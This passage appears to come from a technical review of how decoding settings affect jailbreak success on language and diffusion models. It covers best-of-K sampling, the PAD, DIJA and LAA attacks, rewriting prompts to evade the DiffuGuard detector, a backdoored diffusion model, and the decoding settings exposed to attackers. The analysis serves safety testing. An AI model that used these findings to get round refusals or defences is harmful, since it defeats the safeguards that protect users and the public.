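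Judge errors add up in the same way. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of three human experts and found that GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless replies. If these errors were independent, a request that drew five harmless replies would have a 22% chance of being wrongly counted as broken. A judge probably tends to make the same mistake about similar replies, so the inflation should be smaller, but it still grows with the number of attempts.

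### What changed when temperature rose

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with the same 100 requests on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They drew 49 replies per request at each of the 49 settings, so they could compare one attempt with 49 attempts at the same setting. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, whereas Huang and colleagues had stopped at 1.0.

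On Llama 2 13B Chat, the single-attempt score stayed at about 20% under nearly every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 score rose with temperature, k and p. The two scores behaved differently because, as the temperature rose, many requests that had often succeeded did so less often, while others that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but the new occasional successes matter far more over many attempts.

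An invented example shows how large the effect can be. At a low temperature, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, so the score is 20% however many attempts the attacker makes. At a higher temperature, each of those 20 requests succeeds on 60% of attempts, and each of the other 80 succeeds on 10%. The single-attempt score is still 20%, but the best-of-49 score is 99.5%.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that attack success rises because varied output is combined with many attempts, not because of the decoding configuration itself. Their results for the 13-billion-parameter model support this well. On Llama 2 7B Chat, however, the single-attempt score rose more clearly with temperature, so the conclusion is too strong for that model.

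They also tested whether elaborate attacks do better than repetition. They sent each of 160 requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a temperature of 2.0 and without any attack. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In the earlier comparison, the best of 17 attacks scored 88% on this model, and most of the others scored less than 60%, also with about 50 attempts each. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little.

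The 83% overstates the danger because some of the 160 requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, are not harmful. The same requests also inflate the attacks' scores, so repetition is still a strong baseline. Anyone who presents a new attack with a best-of-K score should show that the attack beats K plain attempts.

### Settings that put some replies out of reach

If $p$ is exactly zero, the formula gives a best-of-K score of zero for every $K$, so more attempts do not help. Decoding rules can make $p$ zero, and changing the rule can make it positive.

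Suppose an autoregressive model, at the start of its reply, gives a refusing word a probability of 0.93 and the next four most likely words a total of 0.05. With top-p at 0.9, the decoder keeps only the refusing word and so always chooses it. With top-k at 5, the decoder keeps all five words and picks one of the other four about 5% of the time. An attacker who tried a thousand times with top-p would get the refusing word every time, while 50 attempts with top-k would probably produce at least one reply that starts differently. That reply might still turn into a refusal later.

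Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) measured a difference of this kind in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*. Their program searches the replies a model could produce under a given decoding rule for one that a judge considers harmful. It first draws ten ordinary samples. If none is harmful, it explores less probable replies, using a scoring model to decide which unfinished ones to pursue. They tested 128 requests and limited each search to ten minutes. A harmful reply counted only if it was at least one ten-thousandth as probable as a typical reply of the same length.

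On Llama 3.1 8B with its default top-p setting, the program found a harmful reply for 24.22% of the requests. With top-k at 5, 10 or 20, it found one for more than 90%. These figures measure how often a thorough search can find a harmful reply, which depended heavily on the decoding rule. They are not the success rates of a single attempt, and most users would see far fewer harmful replies than either figure suggests.

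There are two reasons to doubt the size of the gap, but both are weak. First, the probability threshold depends on the decoding rule, so a rule that spreads probability over more words may lower the threshold for a harmful reply. But when Lin and colleagues made the threshold 10,000 times looser under the default rule, the program found harmful replies for only 31.25% of the requests. Second, top-k can force unlikely words into a reply, and the judge might mistake odd text for harmful text. But a model with latent adversarial training, an additional form of safety training, gave harmful replies to only 2.34% of the requests under top-k and to none under its default rule. If the judge were simply reacting to strange wording, it would probably have flagged more of that model's replies.

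Lin and colleagues also report 30 requests for which the search found no harmful reply under the default setting but found one under every alternative they tried. They take this as support for a hypothesis from Huang and colleagues, that safety training fits a model to its default decoding settings. However, the model may not have been safe on all 30 requests under the default. For this model, 69.53% of the default searches reached the ten-minute limit without an answer, and 24.22% found a harmful reply. The search therefore ruled out a harmful reply above the threshold for only about eight requests. For at least 22 of the 30, it ran out of time, and a longer search might have found harmful replies to some of them.

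The number of attempts still matters a great deal. Lin and colleagues' search found harmful replies for 24.2% of requests, while ordinary repeated sampling on the same model, processing the same number of tokens, found them for 11.7%. A setting can make a harmful reply possible, but finding it may take many attempts or a targeted search.

### Temperature on its own

Park and colleagues provide some evidence that temperature can directly change an attack's odds of success. They tested Llama-2-7B with an attack called LAA, which uses the model's word probabilities. Attack success rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. With 50 requests, that is one success versus ten, a difference of about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Park and colleagues think the attack relies partly on random sampling, and note that its inventors reported their results at temperature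 1.

The result may not hold for other attacks or other requests. PAIR showed no clear trend with temperature on the same model, although its scores never went above 18%. LAA also scored 0% on Llama-2-7B when Park and colleagues used two other sets of requests at temperature 0, and it would be useful to know whether a higher temperature would change that. Still, the rise fits the reanalysis by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which the 7-billion-parameter chat model was also the one whose single-attempt score rose more clearly with temperature.

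Temperature was secondary in Park and colleagues' study, which mainly varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives the model. With the temperature fixed at 0, an instruction to be conscientious raised LAA's success on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%. There was almost no randomness to exploit, so repeated attempts can't explain the change. Temperature also interacted with the system prompt. LAA's scores under different prompts moved closer together as the temperature rose, while those of AutoDAN, another attack, moved apart.

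### When the average hides the effect

Chouldechova and colleagues found a stable average, but the settings could still affect individual requests. For example, half of the requests might succeed 40% of the time under setting A and never under setting B, while the other half do the reverse. Both settings would then score 20% on a single attempt. Two attempts at A would succeed at least once on 32% of the requests, because half of them can't succeed there, while one attempt at each setting would succeed at least once on 40%.

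In this example, the number of attempts is the same in both cases, and the extra eight points come entirely from the change of setting. For one request with success probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ at $K$ settings, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

$$
1 - \prod_{k=1}^{K} (1-p_k)
$$

When $K$ independent attempts are spread across settings, the chance that at least one succeeds is at least as high as with $K$ attempts at the average success probability, and at most as high as with $K$ attempts at the best setting for that request. If the best setting differs between requests, an attacker who doesn't know the best one for each request can gain by mixing settings.

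A tester can also use the same data to calculate the attack success rate at the worst single setting and the share of requests that succeed under at least one setting. These two figures can differ widely. If five settings each let through 20% of the requests, with no overlap, the worst single setting scores 20%, but every request succeeds under some setting. An operator who will run the model at one fixed setting needs the first figure, while the second is more relevant to an attacker who can choose the settings.

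### Five temperatures on a diffusion model

Most published comparisons of decoding settings in diffusion models score each setting separately. This includes most sweeps of step count and reply length, so the main objection doesn't apply to them. For example, Hazimeh and colleagues found that compliance rose sharply with reply length on undefended LLaDA, and that rise can't come from giving the longer replies more attempts.

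The objection does apply to a test that Li and colleagues ran on DiffuGuard, their decoding defence. They used the PAD attack five times on each request, once at each of the temperatures 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, and counted the request as broken if any attempt succeeded. The last column shows what five attempts would produce if every request were equally likely to succeed.

| Model | One attempt | Five attempts, five temperatures | Five attempts, equal chances |
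|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, no defence | 93.65% | 98.85% | 100% |
| LLaDA, defended | 24.42% | 35.96% | 75% |
| Dream, no defence | 99.23% | 100% | 100% |
| Dream, defended | 37.31% | 40.38% | 90% |

The defended models also had a safety reminder in their system prompt, although the results are labeled only as DiffuGuard. The single-attempt scores match the rows of the main results that combine the two. With DiffuGuard alone, PAD succeeded on 59.62% of requests against LLaDA and 31.15% against Dream. The reminder therefore accounts for much of LLaDA's apparent resistance. Li and colleagues did not test DiffuGuard alone under repeated attempts.

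Undefended models were so easy to break that more attempts could add little. For defended LLaDA, the score rose 11.5 points, from 24.42% in the main test to 35.96% when results from five temperatures were pooled. The rise could have come from the extra attempts, from a weakness at some of the temperatures, or from both. The pooled score can't separate these explanations, but it does limit the effect of any one temperature. A request that broke at any temperature counts towards the pooled score, so no single temperature can have scored more than 11.5 points above the main test.

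Extra attempts alone could easily account for the rise. The scores are consistent with a test of 520 requests, of which 127 succeeded on one attempt and 187 succeeded at least once in five. If the first attempt is one of the five, 60 of the 393 requests that failed at first succeeded in the next four attempts. A 4% success rate per attempt on those 393 would produce this result without any effect of temperature. GPT-4 wrongly flagged harmless replies at a similar rate in Park and colleagues' comparison, so judge errors could also explain part of the rise. This comparison is rough because Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini with different instructions.

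The gap between 35.96% and 75% means that the requests differ greatly in how easy they are to break, and that most of those that failed once kept failing. For this attack, within this range of temperatures, whether the defence holds seems to depend much more on the request than on the random draw. An attacker who adapts to the defence can do better than one who repeats the same attack. When Li and colleagues had another language model rewrite the prompts to avoid DiffuGuard's detector, success rose to 65.58% on defended LLaDA and 84.62% on defended Dream.

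### Defences that work by adding randomness

The distinction between one attempt and many also matters for Li and colleagues' annealed remasking rule. One effect of the rule is to make replies more varied, which helps an attacker who can try again.

By the limits given earlier, LLaDA's best-of-K score on WildJailbreak with five attempts must lie between 23.95% and 75% under the ordinary rule, and between 13.35% and 51% under the annealed rule with a starting weight of 0.9. Because these ranges overlap, the annealed rule could be safer on the first attempt and less safe by the fifth. This could happen if mostly the same requests succeed on every run under the ordinary rule, while different ones succeed on each run under the annealed rule.

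Li and colleagues tested repeated sampling with the complete defence, including the repair step and the safety reminder, so their results don't show whether this happens with random remasking alone. Running each rule five times on the same requests would show whether it does.

### Equal attempts at one setting

To separate the effect of settings from the effect of attempts, a tester needs to give the fixed setting as many attempts as the varied settings get in total. For Li and colleagues' test, this means comparing one attempt at each of the five temperatures with five attempts at a temperature of 0.5, using the same requests and the same judge.

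If the two scores are about equal, varying the temperature added nothing beyond more attempts. If the mixed temperatures do clearly better, the settings matter, either because the model is less safe at one of them than at 0.5 or because different temperatures break different requests. Running five attempts at every temperature would show which, and would also give a single-attempt score for each temperature. For 520 requests, this takes 13,000 replies instead of the 2,600 in the original test.

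The comparison should look at which requests changed, because most will have the same outcome with mixed temperatures as with a fixed one. Suppose 30 requests break only with mixed temperatures and 14 break only with the fixed one. The difference is 16 requests, or about 3 points, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. That would be reasonable evidence that temperature has a small effect.

The control relies on randomness, but the most common setting for reproducible tests of diffusion models removes it. At temperature 0 with low-confidence remasking, five attempts at a fixed number of steps should produce the same reply five times, although hardware can introduce small differences. (Chouldechova and colleagues saw replies change between runs of an autoregressive model that should have been deterministic.) Five different step counts can still produce five different replies. The step count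 would then seem to matter even if changing it only varied the reply, much as a new random draw would. A tester who wants to know whether 16 steps are less safe than 128 should therefore use a temperature above 0, draw the same number of replies at each step count, and compare the single-attempt scores as well as the best-of-K scores.

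## What the sweeps over steps, block length and reply length show

Published tests of step count, block length and reply length rarely meet that standard. Most change one setting at a time, and most use an attack that already succeeds on the great majority of requests, so changing a setting can do little to make the model look less safe.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), who devised the PAD attack, ran the widest set of sweeps, reported in *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models*. A smaller set by He and colleagues used requests placed inside a harmless task. The table lists both, along with the reply-length sweeps by Hazimeh and colleagues and by Yamabe and Sakuma.

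| Study | Models | Requests | Judge | Setting varied | Effect on attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaDA, MMaDA | AdvBench sample with PAD | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Steps | Up to 10 points lower at 32 steps |
| | | | | Block length | Within 5 points on chat and reasoning models |
| | | | | Reply length | Little change on chat models |
| He and colleagues | LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 | JailbreakBench, inside a harmless task | GPT-4o | Reply length (128 to 512) and step length (2 to 8) | Little change |
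| Yamabe and Sakuma | LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5, MMaDA | JailbreakBench with planted harmful text | GPT-4o | Reply length (32 to 512) | Little change on the LLaDA models |
| Hazimeh and colleagues | LLaDA | HarmBench, plain | WildGuard | Reply length (64 to 512) | Up from 0.6% to 43.3% |

The last row is the only one with plain requests, and it shows by far the largest effect.

### Steps, blocks and length under PAD

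Zhang and colleagues tested the original and chat versions of LLaDA and two versions of MMaDA, one trained to reason step by step. By default, they generated 256 tokens in blocks of 64, with 128 steps, a temperature of 0.3 and a guidance strength of 1. PAD succeeded on 86% to 97% of requests under these settings.

Cutting the number of steps made the attack less effective. With 32 steps, the decoder commits eight tokens at a time, and success fell by up to 10 points. Zhang and colleagues think the model finds it harder to attend to the planted text when it writes so much at once. The answers may also have got worse. *dParallel* (2025), which trains diffusion models to decode in fewer steps, reports that directly cutting LLaDA's steps substantially lowers its performance. A judge may call garbled instructions harmless, which would make the model look safer even if it refused no more often.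 Zhang and colleagues don't give refusal rates for each step count, which would help to separate the two explanations. They advise against using few steps as a defence because the quality of the text suffers.

Shorter blocks lowered attack success slightly, but the average across block lengths stayed above 85%. Reply length hardly mattered on the chat models, perhaps because PAD spreads its planted text over the whole reply, however long it is.

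In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues repeated the sweeps with a variant that plants text only near the start of the reply. They used blocks of 32 and a guidance strength of 2, and reported exact scores. Reply length now mattered a great deal. On the chat version of LLaDA, success was 80% at 256 and 512 tokens, and 54% at 1,024. On the original version, it fell from 66% at 256 tokens to 30% at 1,024.

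The appendix also covers guidance, which Li and colleagues left off in their safety tests. As guidance strength rose from almost 0 to 2, the attack success rate rose from 65% to 88% on the original MMaDA and from 80% to 94% on the reasoning version. It showed no trend on the chat version of LLaDA, where it stayed between 72% and 82%, and it fell from 76% to 66% on the original LLaDA. Stronger guidance therefore made an attack more effective on the MMaDA models but not on the LLaDA models, and a test with guidance off could miss this.

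These scores are noisy. Most are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 requests, although a few, such as 58.5%, are only possible with more requests. With 50 requests, the standard error of the difference between two scores is usually 6 to 10 points.

The four appendix sweeps also share one configuration, so each model should score roughly the same there in all four. Three models' scores match to the decimal. The original MMaDA scores 90%, 88% and 88% in the sweeps of steps, reply length and guidance, but 64% in the sweep of block length. The 64% comes from either a copying error or a run that went wrong, and it makes this model's block-length results unusable.

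### Settings that change together

Reply length, block length and step count are separate inputs to the decoder, but changing one of them changes how the others work. Take a reply of $L$ tokens in blocks of $B$, with $N$ steps in total. Each block gets $s = NB/L$ steps, and the decoder commits $c = L/N$ tokens per step, so

$$
B = s \times c
$$

Changing the block length therefore means changing either the steps per block or the tokens per step. A study can't isolate the effect of block length, so it should report which of the two it held constant.

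Suppose an operator generates 256 tokens in 64 steps. With a single block, all 64 steps apply to the whole reply. If the operator changes the block length to 32 and keeps the total at 64 steps, the reply has eight blocks with eight steps each. The decoder still commits four tokens per step and takes the same time, but the opening of the reply, where refusals usually appear, must now be final after eight steps instead of up to 64. Restoring 64 steps per block would take 512 steps, twice the number of tokens.

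The shorter window could matter for refusals. In Wang and colleagues' measurements on LLaDA, refusing tokens stayed above their normal level for an average of 21 consecutive steps in runs that ended safely, which is impossible in a block with eight steps. But small blocks also force the decoder to commit its first tokens in the opening, where a refusing word has the most influence. These opposing effects may explain why Zhang and colleagues found so little change with block length. In the appendix version, LLaDA's chat model scored 80%, 78%, 82% and 78% for blocks of 32, 64, 128 and 256.

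Lengthening the reply while keeping the number of steps fixed also makes the decoder commit more tokens per step and spend fewer steps on each block. Zhang and colleagues' list of standard settings implies that they used 128 steps throughout the length sweep. If so, each reply length matches a setting in their step sweep that has the same number of tokens per step and steps per block. The table pairs these settings. In each cell, the first score comes from the step sweep (256 tokens, with 256, 128, 64 and 32 steps from top to bottom) and the second from the length sweep (128 steps, with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens).

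| Tokens per step | Steps per block | LLaDA, original | LLaDA, chat | MMaDA, original | MMaDA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 54 / 58% | 76 / 58% | 60 / 78% | 84 / 78% |
| 2 | 16 | 66 / 66% | 80 / 80% | 90 / 88% | 94 / 94% |
| 4 | 8 | 62 / 50% | 82 / 80% | 62 / 82% | 90 / 90% |
| 8 | 4 | 50.5 / 30% | 58.5 / 54% | 64 / 50% | 80 / 66% |

On the chat version of LLaDA, going from two to eight tokens per step lowered measured safety by 21.5 points when the number of steps was cut and by 26 points when the reply was lengthened. Most of the apparent effect of length on this model could therefore come from having too few steps. Fewer steps account for half of the fall on the reasoning version of MMaDA (14 of 28 points) and less than half on the original LLaDA (15.5 of 36), so length probably has some effect of its own.

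Zhang and colleagues explain the failures at 1,024 tokens differently. They saw replies begin coherently and then repeat meaningless words until the end, and they think the planted text was too far away to guide the rest. But Google DeepMind also saw repetition when DiffusionGemma ran with too few steps for its training. Raising the steps to 512 for the 1,024-token replies would show which explanation is right.

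On all four models, attack success was lower at 32 steps than at 128, and it was also lower at 256 steps, by 4 to 30 points. The step sweep in this table therefore doesn't support a simple rule that more steps are safer, or that fewer are. Attack success tended to peak at the standard settings. It was highest at 128 steps on three of the four models, and highest or tied for highest at 256 tokens on all four. We would expect this pattern if Zhang and colleagues developed the attack at those settings. Adjusting the attack to other settings might recover much of the lost success, so the lower scores there are weak evidence that those settings are safer.

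### Requests inside a harmless task

He and colleagues seem to have avoided the problem with reply length. They tested replies of 128, 256 and 512 tokens with the "denoising step length" fixed at 4, and then step lengths of 2, 4 and 8 with the reply fixed at 128 tokens. They don't define step length clearly, and at one point they call the three values steps. It most likely means tokens per step, because their usual configuration has 32 steps for 128 tokens, or four tokens per step.

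On that reading, the second sweep covers totals of 64, 32 and 16 steps, and the first raises the total from 32 to 128 steps as the reply grows. If the numbers were total step counts, the decoder would have to write 128 tokens in as few as two passes, and the replies would be barely readable and even less likely to be harmful.

Attack success stayed high at every setting on both LLaDA models, and He and colleagues conclude that the attack isn't sensitive to reply length or step count. That fairly describes their measurements, but the test had limited ability to detect a change. These requests had already succeeded at least 86% of the time in the main experiments, so the score could rise by at most 14 points, and with 100 requests only a change of about 10 points or more would stand out from sampling error. The sweep does show that an operator can't protect LLaDA from nested requests by changing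 the reply length or step count within these ranges.

### How a strong attack hides the effect of a setting

If an attack already succeeds nearly every time, no setting can raise its success rate much further. Percentage points are a poor measure here because the same underlying change changes the rate a lot in the middle of the scale and only a little near either end.

Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, give a fairer comparison. Suppose that every request has the same chance $p$ of success and that a new setting multiplies the odds by $k$. The new success rate is

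$$
p' = \frac{kp}{1 - p + kp}
$$

The table shows what happens when a setting triples the odds, and how easily a test with 100 requests at each setting would notice.

| Success before | Success after | Rise in points | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.8% | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 25.0% | 15.0 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 75.0% | 25.0 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| 97% | 99.0% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

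At 90% or 97%, a tester would probably report that the setting makes no difference, even though it would more than double the number of harmful replies to requests that usually fail.

Hazimeh and colleagues' scores for undefended LLaDA show this happening. Under low-confidence remasking, lengthening the reply from 128 to 512 tokens raised attack success by 34 points on plain requests but by only 3 points under PAIR. The odds of success rose by similar factors, 7.8 for plain requests and 7.2 for PAIR, though the PAIR figure is rough because it depends on seven failed attacks at 128 tokens and one at 512. A tester who had run only PAIR would have concluded that reply length was unimportant, when it may matter equally for both.

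A sweep with a saturated attack can't show increases in the attack's success, but it can still show whether a setting gives any protection. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) is the extreme case. It tests a model with a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker trains into the model and sets off with a trigger in the prompt. The backdoor worked 100% of the time at every step count from 32 to 1,024, so running fewer steps gave no protection in that range. The text did become more natural as the steps increased. The result has little bearing on refusals, because success here means that the model produced the attacker's chosen text.

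Scores near zero cause the opposite problem. For plain requests to LLaDA, Wang and colleagues report scores of about 1% on StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, or about four requests and one request respectively. These sets can't show whether a setting makes the model safer, and a setting that doubled the odds of a harmful reply would add only a few requests. LLaDA's HarmBench score of 28.75% in the same tests is far enough from 0% and 100% for a sweep to detect a change in either direction. Dream is harder to test because its plain HarmBench scores are low, from 0.2% in Jeung and colleagues' tests to 10.00% in Wang and colleagues'. A sweep on Dream probably needs mildly disguised requests to start from a high enough score.

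### Plain requests and harmless ones

Hazimeh and colleagues found that LLaDA answered more ordinary harmful requests when the reply was long, as did Yamabe and Sakuma. Neither team varied the number of steps or the block length on these requests, and none of the other sweeps above used them. There is therefore the least evidence about ordinary misuse for step count and block length, the settings that operators change most often for speed.

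Comparing separate studies does not reliably fill this gap. He and colleagues ran LLaDA with 32 steps for 128 tokens, and 15% of plain JailbreakBench requests succeeded. Yamabe and Sakuma used 128 steps for the same length, and 2.0% succeeded. GPT-4o judged the responses in both studies. The difference is consistent with He and colleagues' theory, which predicts that more steps make the model safer. But Yamabe and Sakuma also used random remasking, and the two teams may have given GPT-4o different instructions.

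Scores for the DIJA attack differ widely between studies for reasons unrelated to the settings under test. On LLaDA with JailbreakBench requests, the attack succeeded 81% of the time for He and colleagues, 92.0% for Yamabe and Sakuma, and 8% for Wang and colleagues. The choice of judge doesn't explain the low figure, because when two people and another moderation model assessed the same replies, the scores were 12%, 14% and 13%. The rest of the gap must come from how each team built the attack or ran the decoder. With unexplained differences of 70 points or more, a 13-point difference between two studies is no substitute for a sweep by one team.

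Reply length can change how well a model answers without changing how often it refuses. In *Re-Mask and Redirect*, Singh (2026) tested LLaDA with an attack that needs control of the decoder. As replies grew from 64 to 512 tokens, the attack's success rate fell from 94% to 52% because the text lost quality, but at least 86% of replies were still not refusals. Testers should therefore score non-refusal and harmful content separately.

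None of the sweeps includes refusal rates for harmless requests at each setting. The available figures, such as Hazimeh and colleagues' XSTest scores, come from single configurations. If Yamabe and Sakuma are right that a long row of masks resembles a request for a long answer, a longer reply length would make the model less likely to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. An operator who lengthened replies would then see fewer complaints about needless refusals and might count this as an improvement, even though the model was also answering more harmful requests.

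### Confidence thresholds and fast decoders

Every sweep described above used a fixed schedule, and nobody appears to have published a safety score for a diffusion model running with a confidence threshold. Predictions of how a threshold would affect safety therefore have to be based on what researchers know about refusals and on tests of how thresholds affect other tasks.

The default threshold varies between systems. *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists 0.9 for Fast-dLLM v2 and SDAR, two systems that write block by block, and 0.7 for LLaDA2.1. At those defaults, Fast-dLLM v2 and SDAR committed about two or three tokens per step on average, and LLaDA2.1 about five to eight. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Language Models with Context Selection and Target Weighting* (2026) points out that the decoder also includes any rule for revising text and any fallback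 rule for steps on which no prediction reaches the threshold. Two systems with the same threshold may therefore produce different text from the same model.

Two or three tokens per step is close to the pace in the safety studies, where Li and colleagues committed two and He and colleagues four. A threshold decoder spreads its commitments less evenly, committing the most tokens where the text is predictable, and refusals are among the most predictable things a chat model writes. Wang and colleagues found that 97% of LLaDA's safe replies to JailbreakBench requests followed the same apologetic pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that, for plain harmful requests, LLaDA predicted a refusal with high confidence at the start of the block and mostly end-of-text tokens in the middle and later parts.

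For plain requests, then, a threshold decoder should commit most of the refusal in the first pass or two, along with many of the end-of-text tokens after it. Later steps could do little to undo this short reply. Attack success should be about the same as under a fixed schedule, or slightly lower. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect on ordinary tasks, where decoding by confidence makes Dream commit end-of-text tokens too early and cut its answers short. That would lower attack success on Dream too, although truncated answers are not refusals.

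Disguised requests are more of a concern, because compliant answers also open with formulaic phrases. If the network is confident about such an opening, the decoder will commit the whole phrase at once, before it has any other context. In Bach and colleagues' tests, LLaDA's predictions partly recovered from one disturbed token but not from eight, and a decoder that commits five to eight tokens per step could reach eight in one or two steps.

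*Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* gives a coding example of how this can go wrong. On one HumanEval problem, SDAR's parallel decoder committed a high-confidence equals sign early. The program then lacked a check for empty input that should have come before it, and failed one of the tests. The same model passed when the decoder filled in the text from left to right. A refusal or warning at the start of an answer could disappear in the same way, although nobody has looked for this.

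Lowering the threshold doesn't necessarily make a refusal less likely. In the earlier example, a complying word has a probability of 0.95 and a refusing word in another position has 0.80. With a threshold of 0.9, the decoder commits only the complying word. With a threshold of 0.7, it commits both, and the refusing word stays in the reply. The opening then contradicts itself, and later steps could resolve it either way. The direction of the effect depends on how often refusing words fall just below the usual threshold, which researchers could measure from the network's probabilities without judging any replies.

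At low thresholds, a loss of quality would probably lower attack success as well. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that on LLaDA, reducing Fast-dLLM's threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 cut the score on HumanEval from 43.29 to 27.44 and on MBPP from 40.2 to 24.8. *Follow the Latent Roadmap* shows a smaller loss on Dream, where lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.6 reduced HumanEval accuracy from 52.4% to 42.7% while the speed-up over the standard decoder rose from 2.7 to 5.7 times. If harmful answers deteriorated at the same rate as LLaDA's HumanEval score, which fell by 37%, an attack success rate of 24% would fall to about 15% even if the model refused no more often. That drop would be about as large as the one Li and colleagues obtained with annealed remasking from a starting weight of 0.6.

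Fast decoders could also disrupt defences that count steps. Wang and colleagues' early-refusal decoder watches only the first eight steps and waits for a signal to last three of them. At five to eight tokens per step, a decoder would have committed 10 to 16 tokens in the first two steps, up to half of a 32-token block, before the method could act. The three-step condition may not be essential, since DIJA succeeded on 7 of 100 JailbreakBench requests without it and 6 with it. But Wang and colleagues ran that test at the decoder's ordinary speed, and it is unclear whether a shorter wait would be enough at a faster one.

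## Who controls the decoding settings

In Hazimeh and colleagues' tests, undefended LLaDA complied with far more plain harmful requests when the reply length was 512 tokens than when it was 64. How much this matters depends on who can change the reply length. An attacker who can set it will choose 512. Otherwise, the attacker has to accept whatever length the operator chose, perhaps purely for speed or cost.

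The four cases in the table apply to individual settings as well as whole products, because a provider may let customers choose the temperature but not the number of steps.

| Case | Who chooses | Example | What it means for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The user, for every setting | DiffusionGemma on a home computer | An attacker can pick the least safe configuration |
| Partly open interface | The user for some settings, the provider for the rest | Inception's Mercury | An attacker can search only the exposed settings |
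| Closed service | The provider | Gemini Diffusion | An attacker gets whatever the provider runs |
| Change made for speed | The provider, or a company that hosts someone else's model | A new sampler for DiffusionGemma | Every user gets a configuration that nobody may have tested |

### Open weights

Users of DiffusionGemma normally control every decoding setting. Its weights are open, so they can ignore the settings Google recommends. SGLang, a program for running models on a server, has settings for step count and block size. Google intends the model mainly for people running it on their own hardware, and a compressed version fits on a consumer graphics card. Google's model card, *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*, showed about 1.95 million downloads in a month.

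The decoding settings are therefore an attack surface, though not the largest one. Anyone with the weights can also insert text into an unfinished reply or retrain the model, and Google DeepMind promotes DiffusionGemma as cheap to fine-tune. Someone who has trained a model not to refuse has little need to search for an unsafe number of decoding steps. But changing a setting takes no data and almost no skill, and ordinary users do it for reasons unrelated to safety.

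Open weights also make some defences optional. Li and colleagues assume a defender who runs the model and can read its internal states. When the user runs the model instead, they can leave out DiffuGuard or the ReFuse detector. Safety that developers train into the weights, as in A2D and recovery alignment, is harder to remove because that takes further training.

### What Mercury's customers can set

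Inception sells access to Mercury, a family of diffusion models, through an API. Its documentation includes Inception's *create a chat completion*, Inception's *Reasoning Efforts*, Inception's *Streaming & Diffusion* and Inception's *Create a fill-in-the-middle completion*. Together they offer these controls:

| Setting | What a customer can do |
|---|---|
| Reply length | Set a cap of up to 50,000 tokens on Mercury 2, 65,536 on Mercury 2.5 and 131,072 on Mercury 3 |
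| Temperature | Choose a value from 0.5 to 1 |
| Speed mode | Choose instant, low, medium or high on Mercury 2 and 2.5 |
| Intermediate steps | Watch the text change, without editing it |
| Infilling | Supply the text before and after a gap in a program |
| Steps, block length, remasking rule | Nothing |

If a customer requests a temperature outside the allowed range, Inception resets it to the default and adds a warning to the response. A tester who requests 0 to get repeatable replies will get 0.75 on Mercury 2, or 1 on the newer models, and will report the wrong configuration if they miss the warning. The temperature also changes for a customer who moves from Mercury 2 to Mercury 2.5 without ever setting one, because the two models have different defaults.

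Inception's cap on reply length may not work like LLaDA's reply length. Inception sends text to the customer in blocks, so the cap may only stop the output, without setting in advance how much space the network has. If so, LLaDA's higher compliance when given more space might not carry over. Inception does not document how the cap affects decoding, but a tester could check whether compliance changes with the cap by sending the same plain harmful requests under several caps.

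It is also unclear what the speed modes do to the decoder. Inception describes them as controlling how much the model deliberates before it answers, which could leave the number of denoising steps unchanged. They do change the default token cap, which on Mercury 3 is 8,192 in instant mode and 131,072 in high. LiteLLM, a tool for calling models from many providers, also lists a "realtime" option that optimises for the lowest latency. Reports of Mercury's safety scores should therefore state the mode, because a score measured in one mode may not hold in another.

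Customers who turn on the "diffusing" option see the full text after each refinement. If an early draft contains harmful instructions and later steps replace them with a refusal, customers have already seen the instructions, but scores based on finished replies would not reflect this. A provider that offers this option should have a judge check the drafts too.

Infilling gives the customer more influence over the text. Like an attacker using DIJA, an infilling customer supplies some of the text around what the model writes. The access is narrower, though, because there is only one gap, and a separate code model fills it. Inception's *Create a code edit completion* describes a similar service for rewriting part of a program. Autoregressive models can also offer infilling, so the risk isn't unique to diffusion. The infilling service also accepts top-k and top-p, which are missing from LiteLLM's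 list of chat settings. Lin and colleagues' search found far more harmful replies from an autoregressive model under top-k than under its default rule, so these settings are worth testing separately.

### Ten requests to Gemini Diffusion

Gemini Diffusion is the clearest example of a service where only the provider chooses the decoding settings. He and colleagues appear to have published the only outside test of a closed diffusion model. They placed ten JailbreakBench requests inside harmless tasks, entered them into Gemini Diffusion by hand because it had no public API, and got unsafe replies to five. They call the result preliminary.

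Gemini Diffusion's five failures in ten requests are enough to show that it doesn't reliably refuse this kind of request. If it failed on only 5% of them, the chance of five or more failures in ten would be about 1 in 16,000. But ten requests are too few to estimate how often it fails, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%. In the same study, the attack succeeded on 33% of JailbreakBench requests against Dream, and a model with that failure rate would fail on five or more of ten requests about one time in five. With 50 failures in 100 requests, the interval would narrow to about 40% to 60%.

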